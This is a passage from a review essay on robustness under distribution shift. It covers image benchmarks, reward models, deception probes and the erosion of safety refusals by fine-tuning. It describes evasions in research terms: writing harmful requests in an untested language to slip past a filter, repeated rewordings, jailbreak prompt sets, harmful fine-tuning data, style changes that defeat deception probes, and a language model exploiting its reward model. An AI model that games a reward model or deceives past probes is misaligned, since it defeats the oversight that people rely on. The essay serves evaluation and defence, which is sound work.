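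The tabular correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it pools 15 tasks. Every method scores high on easy tasks and low on hard ones, both inside and outside the training distribution. That alone would produce a strong correlation, even if the methods' order within each task were random.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, accept that the pattern is common but draw a different conclusion from it. An invented example with three camera-trap classifiers shows their reasoning:

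| What the classifier uses | Familiar cameras | New cameras where the background still helps | New cameras where the background misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal only | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The animal and some background | 85 | 82 | 70 |
| The animal and much background | 90 | 84 | 60 |

In the third column, the classifier that relies most on the background loses 6 points at the new cameras but is still the most accurate there. Accuracy at the new cameras rises with accuracy at the original ones ("accuracy on the line"), and a method that removed the background would look harmful. In the last column the order reverses, and the same method would win by 20 points. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies cannot appear when those conditions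 hold. They therefore call a benchmark with this correlation misspecified for judging whether a method removes spurious features.

They applied this test to image datasets from DomainBed and *WILDS*, and most showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of what such datasets leave out, in which a network was trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube does well on similar X-rays but misses the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

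### Mild shifts or missing ones

If natural shifts seldom turn a useful feature into a misleading one, ERM's good record is a fair guide to what users can expect. But such reversals may be common and benchmarks may contain too few of them, in which case the record is weak evidence about the most dangerous failures.

Large drops in accuracy don't settle the matter, because accuracy can drop without a reversal, as in the third column of the example. The intensive care data and the datasets that *WILDS* rejected favour the first reading, since they include real changes of region, user or place that did little or no harm. But *WILDS* and TableShift selected datasets by the size of the drop. Neither looked for reversals, so the scarcity of reversals in these benchmarks is poor evidence that reversals are rare in the world. As a further reason for doubt, Dong and colleagues mention that NICO++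 measured how inputs and labels shifted in earlier datasets and found that these covered only a narrow range.

In a follow-up study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks do contain harmful shifts, which averages conceal. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for test examples that the models most accurate on familiar data tended to get wrong, separating out those that were simply hard to classify. They report subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to be less accurate.

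A search through thousands of test examples will find some with this pattern by chance, so the size of a subset is not enough to establish a spurious correlation. The subsets are also semantically coherent, meaning their examples have something recognizable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. If the result holds up, an overall correlation can't rule out harmful shifts in a dataset, and a method could outperform ERM on one part of the test set while only matching it on average.

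Harmful correlations might also be present but impossible for any method to learn to remove from the available data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests this as an explanation for earlier benchmark results. The paper's conditions for successful removal roughly hold where the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between groups, as in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. In DomainBed-style data, the changes are subtle and involve many features, so the conditions may fail. This is an interpretation of existing results, not a new test. It fits the toxic-comment results in *WILDS*, where the groups were known in advance and specialized methods gained most.

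The misspecification argument weakens the case that ERM is safe, but it gives less support to the methods that lost to ERM. In the intensive care records, Zhang and colleagues supplied the reversal that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues find missing from most benchmarks, and the specialized methods recovered only a small part of the loss. Those methods gained more on Waterbirds and Spawrious, so such a small recovery isn't inevitable, but the natural datasets offer few comparable cases. The later abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without anyone designing the change. Such datasets would test the methods better, but measuring how often reversals happen would require a sample of ordinary deployments that nobody had selected for either a large drop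 or a reversal.

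## What the evidence means for robustness claims about deployed AI

When developers describe an AI system as robust, they may mean any of three things:

- A method beats tuned ERM. This compares two ways of training on particular datasets.
- A system is robust to a named shift. This concerns one trained system and requires a minimum level of performance, whatever method produced it.
- A system is safe to deploy. This also depends on which inputs the system will meet, how much harm each error does, and which other safeguards would catch it.

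Suppose a company trains a filter to detect harmful requests to a chatbot and tests it in five languages absent from the training data. Half the test requests are harmful, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Language | Tuned ERM | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 96 |
| B | 96 | 95 |
| C | 95 | 95 |
| D | 94 | 93 |
| E | 48 | 51 |
| Average | 86 | 86 |

The two methods tie on average, and both are close to guessing in language E. A method that scored 60 percent there would beat ERM by 12 points and still be of little use. But plain ERM may be robust enough for a company that serves only languages A to D.

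The filter's safety depends on who writes the requests. If 1 percent of ordinary traffic is in language E and the rest is spread evenly over the other languages, the filter trained with ERM classifies 95 percent of requests correctly. But anyone who wants a harmful answer can write in language E, where the filter does no better than chance.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to raise that score. People can only label answers they can judge, so the reward model also has to work on answers unlike its training data. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of generalization on 69 distribution shifts, using LLaMA-30B, now an old model, to choose which of two answers follows an instruction better.

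In "extreme" shifts, the new data is simply very different from the training data, while "probing" shifts are designed to test for a particular failure. The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA. A model trained this way on Python problems scored 84 percent on US history questions. But after training on general instructions and exam questions, the model favoured blatantly disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

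Clymer and colleagues measured the benefit of training as (S − Z) / T. S is the model's accuracy on the new data, and T is the accuracy it can reach after training on such data. Z is the accuracy of a simple rule that picks whichever answer is more predictable to the original language model.

| Method | 15 selected shifts | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
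| Mass Mean Shift | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 86% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 94% |
| Random choice | −0.01 | −0.24 | 0.08 | 50% |

Mass Mean Shift takes the difference between the network's average activations for good and bad answers and scores new answers along that direction. This is close to the class-mean classifiers on frozen features that did well in few-shot learning. Mass Mean Shift beat fine-tuning on the 15 selected shifts, but Clymer and colleagues chose them partly because standard fine-tuning generalized badly there. In the wider groups, the two methods tied on extreme shifts and differed by 0.05 on probing ones. The paper's main text describes no search over LoRA's settings, so the fine-tuning baseline may not have been well tuned.

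The row for random guessing matters more for deployment. On probing shifts, random guessing scored 0.08 because the predictability rule did worse than chance, and fine-tuning scored only 0.01 higher. Mass Mean Shift may be the better method, but it was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 selected shifts, and neither it nor fine-tuning made the reward model robust to these shifts.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead changes the objective, reweighting training examples to match the worst shift within a set distance of the training data, much as Group DRO does for known groups. Its experiments tested models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on RewardBench and two other benchmarks outside the training data. The hyperparameters came from an earlier paper "with minimal tuning". Confirming any advantage over ordinary training would therefore require re-running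 the experiments with a proper hyperparameter search, as it did for Group DRO on Waterbirds.

### Harmfulness classifiers and deception probes

For toxic comment classifiers, a wider hyperparameter search narrowed Group DRO's lead over standard training (ERM) on the worst group, but the lead remained clear.

A deception probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a language model's internal activations and estimates whether an answer is deceptive. Such probes have reported AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. But according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a change of writing style alone reduced Kumar's probes on the 27-billion-parameter model to chance performance.

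Adding varied writing styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. The baseline had failed because its training data was narrow. Similarly, in the multimodal re-run, an extra training domain helped more than a specialized method. These results do not show that the probes can recognize new kinds of deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a study that trained probes on models instructed to deceive, then applied them to models that deceive without instruction. The probes worked on one model but failed on another whose reasoning and final answer diverged.

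*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared probes across several types of deception. The baseline was a linear classifier trained on a simple dataset with a pair of instructions, one honest and one deceptive. A single improved probe for all types raised AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results (oracle selection) raised it by 0.108, though this gain includes some luck. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, so it is also the most important setting to search when tuning the baseline.

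A specialized probe can also have a clear lead. On politically motivated falsehoods, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for its EFC probe, 0.94 for an ensemble of small neural networks and 0.89 for an ensemble of linear probes. The neural network ensemble closes over half of the gap between the linear probes and EFC. The remaining gap is still substantial, because EFC ranks only 2 percent of honest and deceptive pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6 percent for the neural network ensemble.

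### Safety training as something a model can forget

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken those refusals. In continual learning terms, safety is the earlier task and the model forgets it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer.

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this loss comes from poor training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, varying the batch size, learning rate, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (combining gradients from several batches before each update). The table gives the attack success rate, followed by a usefulness score out of 10.

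| Training | Safety examples used in training | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | No | 15.96 / 4.46 | 18.46 / 4.98 |
| Tuned settings | No | 4.62 / 4.89 | 8.08 / 4.67 |
| Mixing in safety examples | Yes | 4.81 / 4.30 | 9.81 / 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.58 / 3.81 | 2.31 / 4.16 |
| Weight averaging | No | 2.70 / 4.33 | 3.08 / 5.38 |

Tuning alone removed most of the harmful answers on Dolly and did as well as mixing in safety examples. The percentages are consistent with a test of 520 prompts, and if so, the two methods' results differ by one prompt. A-GEM, which removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples, was safer but less useful. With Qwen2.5-3B, tuning reduced attack success from 63.5 to 13.3 percent, while A-GEM reduced it to 2.5 percent.

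The main text doesn't describe separate prompts for choosing the settings, so the 4.62 percent may include some luck, though luck can't explain a fall from 16 percent. A larger problem is that Kim and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained certain refusal phrases. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around refusals, a language model judged the answers instead, and tuning lowered attack success only from 57.5 to 48.9 percent. Tuning also lowered the model's score on harmless prompts from the same collection, from 80.5 to 74.8 percent.

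The weight-averaging result is hard to interpret. The published formula gives at least three quarters of the weight to the newest parameters at each update, which would do little to keep the model near its starting point, though the code may differ from the formula.

Tuning protects a model's refusals only if someone measures them during the search. *DataRx* (2026) compared two learning rates on three models and seven tasks. The higher rate usually gave better accuracy on the new task, so a customer who tunes for task accuracy alone would tend to choose it. Mistral, initially the least safe of the three models, lost much of its safety even at the lower rate.

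Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of safety in fine-tuning to poor optimization choices rather than an inherent trade-off. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how much safety and capability a model can have together. The two results are compatible because common settings can fall well short of those limits.

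### Safety examples and specialized defences

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a company lets customers fine-tune its model. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on customer data in which 10 percent of the examples were harmful. The defences that stored safety examples used 5 percent as many of them as there were customer examples. The table shows attack success rates, and its last column shows the share of harmless requests refused, averaged over the three tasks.

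| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 | 1.1 |
| SafeInstr (mixes in safety examples) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 | not reported |
| DER | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 13.1 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 16.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 | 72.4 | 35.5 | not reported |

SafeInstr, the simplest remedy, cut the average from about 81 to 6.5 percent by replaying safety examples. DER also replays safety examples, but trains the model to reproduce its original output scores (logits) on them. DER and Lisa, a specialized defence, lowered the average by another 3 points. SafeLoRA, which projects weight changes onto directions associated with safety, did far worse than SafeInstr.

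LwF penalizes changes in the model's internal representations of the customer's data and stores no safety examples. It seems to offer the best balance in the table, but its attack success rates match its rates on clean data to a tenth of a point for all three tasks, which suggests a copying error. When 20 percent of the mathematics data was harmful, LwF's attack success rate rose to 55.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for DER.

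Alssum and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, so they did not tune the plain fine-tuning baseline, although four of them had also worked on the Kim study. With 10 percent harmful data, better settings would probably not have closed the gap of more than 70 points. The results with clean data are more doubtful, because plain fine-tuning reached 66.0 percent attack success after training on mathematics but only 6.2 percent after sentiment classification.

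Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used a better-matched control and measured the cost of replay more fully. They fine-tuned two models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000. The loss was

task loss + β × (loss on the stored safe answers) + α × (squared difference from the original model's logits).

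Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives the four training conditions below. The plain condition used the same batches and number of updates as the others, but its model learned nothing from the safety examples. Scores are averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral-7B: attack success | Mistral-7B: harmless refused | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
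| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain (α = 0, β = 0) | 71.2 | 4.9 | 41.7 | 8.3 |
| Stored answers (β = 1) | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Original logits (α = 1) | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Replaying stored answers almost eliminated harmful answers but made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests in a deliberately difficult set. The share of harmful requests that got no harmful answer, minus the share of harmless requests refused, was 35 points before fine-tuning and 33 after replay. On this set, Mistral became more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On XSTest, where the original model refused fewer harmless requests, this difference rose from 43 to 71 points, so replay did help Mistral tell the two apart there.

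Matching the original logits mostly preserves whatever the model did before. That is useful if the original model was safe, but Mistral already answered more than half of the harmful prompts. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so a customer who checked only those scores would not notice the extra refusals.

In this comparison, the specialized defence was the method left untuned. With a common threshold, SafeLoRA lowered Llama's attack success from 38.3 percent under the study's original plain training to 20.3 percent, but it did not help on Mistral. Raising the threshold in one Mistral test lowered attack success from 77.5 to 50.4 percent. *AsFT* (2025), which proposes another defence, reports the opposite problem, that mixing in safety examples works only within a narrow range of learning rates.

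None of these studies tuned plain fine-tuning, safety replay and specialized defences equally thoroughly. For a provider with safety data, the evidence still favours mixing some into the fine-tuning data and adjusting the amount before trying anything more complicated. In Alssum and colleagues' mathematics test, DER kept attack success at 3.5 percent with only 50 examples. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the network instead of erasing it, which might explain why so few examples are enough.

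The right mixture is harder to find. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports failures when the balance between task loss and safety loss stays fixed. Many users of open models also lack the original safety data, and *GR-SAP* (2026) warns that public substitutes may be poorly checked or incomplete. The paper proposes generating replay examples instead.

### Shifts that respond to the model

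The image benchmarks fix their test domains in advance, so the test images don't change in response to what a classifier learns, such as ignoring a particular camera's background. A deployed system, however, can change the distribution of its own inputs, and people can look for inputs that make it fail.

In reinforcement learning, the system itself can cause a distribution shift. A value model predicts how well a language model's unfinished answer will turn out, and this prediction guides further training. As the language model changes, its answers move away from those the value model learned from. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a plain value model, which outputs a number, with one that generates its assessment as text. The generative version had a modestly lower squared error on familiar data and less than half the plain model's error on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics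 problems. The paper suggests that this explains the generative version's growing advantage during training. However, the error test used fixed datasets, so it is only indirect evidence of how the value models handle answers that keep changing.

Clymer and colleagues point out that a language model trained with a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so the reward model has to work in the worst case. Good average accuracy on 69 fixed distribution shifts would not be enough. *The Truth Was Never Gone* likewise cites evidence that deception learned through rewards can make probes less accurate.

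People who attack a system can also try more than once. If each rewording of a harmful request had an independent 4.62 percent chance of success, the rate Kim and colleagues measured after tuning, the chance that at least one of fifty rewordings would succeed is about 91 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is still weak evidence that a system will withstand someone who keeps trying. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note a similar limitation in their own results, since they did not test attacks that adapt to the model.

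The finding that ERM often ties with specialized methods does not directly apply to adversarial attacks, because it describes average accuracy on shifts that nobody chose in response to the model. But the mistakes that make comparisons between methods misleading can exaggerate the performance of a defence as easily as that of an image classifier.

### When the harmful shift is known in advance

The case for specialized methods is strongest when developers can describe the failure before deployment. Natarajan and colleagues found in synthetic tests that probes matched to a known type of deception can achieve the larger gain without the oracle. They recommend that organizations define the threats they face and choose probes to match. Group DRO also gained most where experimenters knew the rare groups.

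Providers of fine-tuning services know that customers will change the model, that this may weaken its refusals, and that some customers may upload harmful data. They can prepare for this without guessing which spurious feature might matter. But their preparations may cover only the case they expected. LwF, for example, failed on data with more harmful examples.

The baseline should have the same advance knowledge as a specialized method. Kumar knew that writing style would vary, and an ordinary probe trained on several styles was enough. If the company with the language filter expects requests in language E, it should first add labelled examples in E to ordinary training. A specialized objective is worth its extra complexity if it beats the filter trained this way, or if the company can't get the examples.

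### What a credible robustness claim reports

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge a robustness claim:

- **The shift.** The developer should say what changes, what stays the same, how the test domains came to be chosen, and whether anyone can adapt inputs to the system.
- **The tuned baseline.** For safety after fine-tuning, a second baseline should mix in safety examples.
- **The search budgets.** These should be equal, and should count trials of a probe's instruction pair or a defence's threshold.
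- **The selection rule.** It should be blind to the test data, so harmful prompts used to choose a learning rate can't also provide the reported attack success rate.
- **Performance in the worst domain.** The developer should put this next to the average and include the cost in refused harmless requests. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues for limiting how often safety gets worse during fine-tuning, because an acceptable average can hide complete failures on a few requests.
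- **The uncertainty.** Repeated runs should vary everything that could change the result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that most such experiments run only once, with fixed settings, and that different judges can disagree about the same answer.

Varying only the random seed can greatly understate the uncertainty in a result. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's plain fine-tuning of Llama, attack success had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across three seeds but 16.8 across three task orders. Small tests also can't rule out rare failures. If a model gave no harmful answers to 240 independently drawn prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence.

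With 1,000 test requests per language, the company could report that its tuned ERM filter is 94 percent accurate in language D, with a sampling error of about 1.5 points either way. It would also have to report that the filter does not work in language E.
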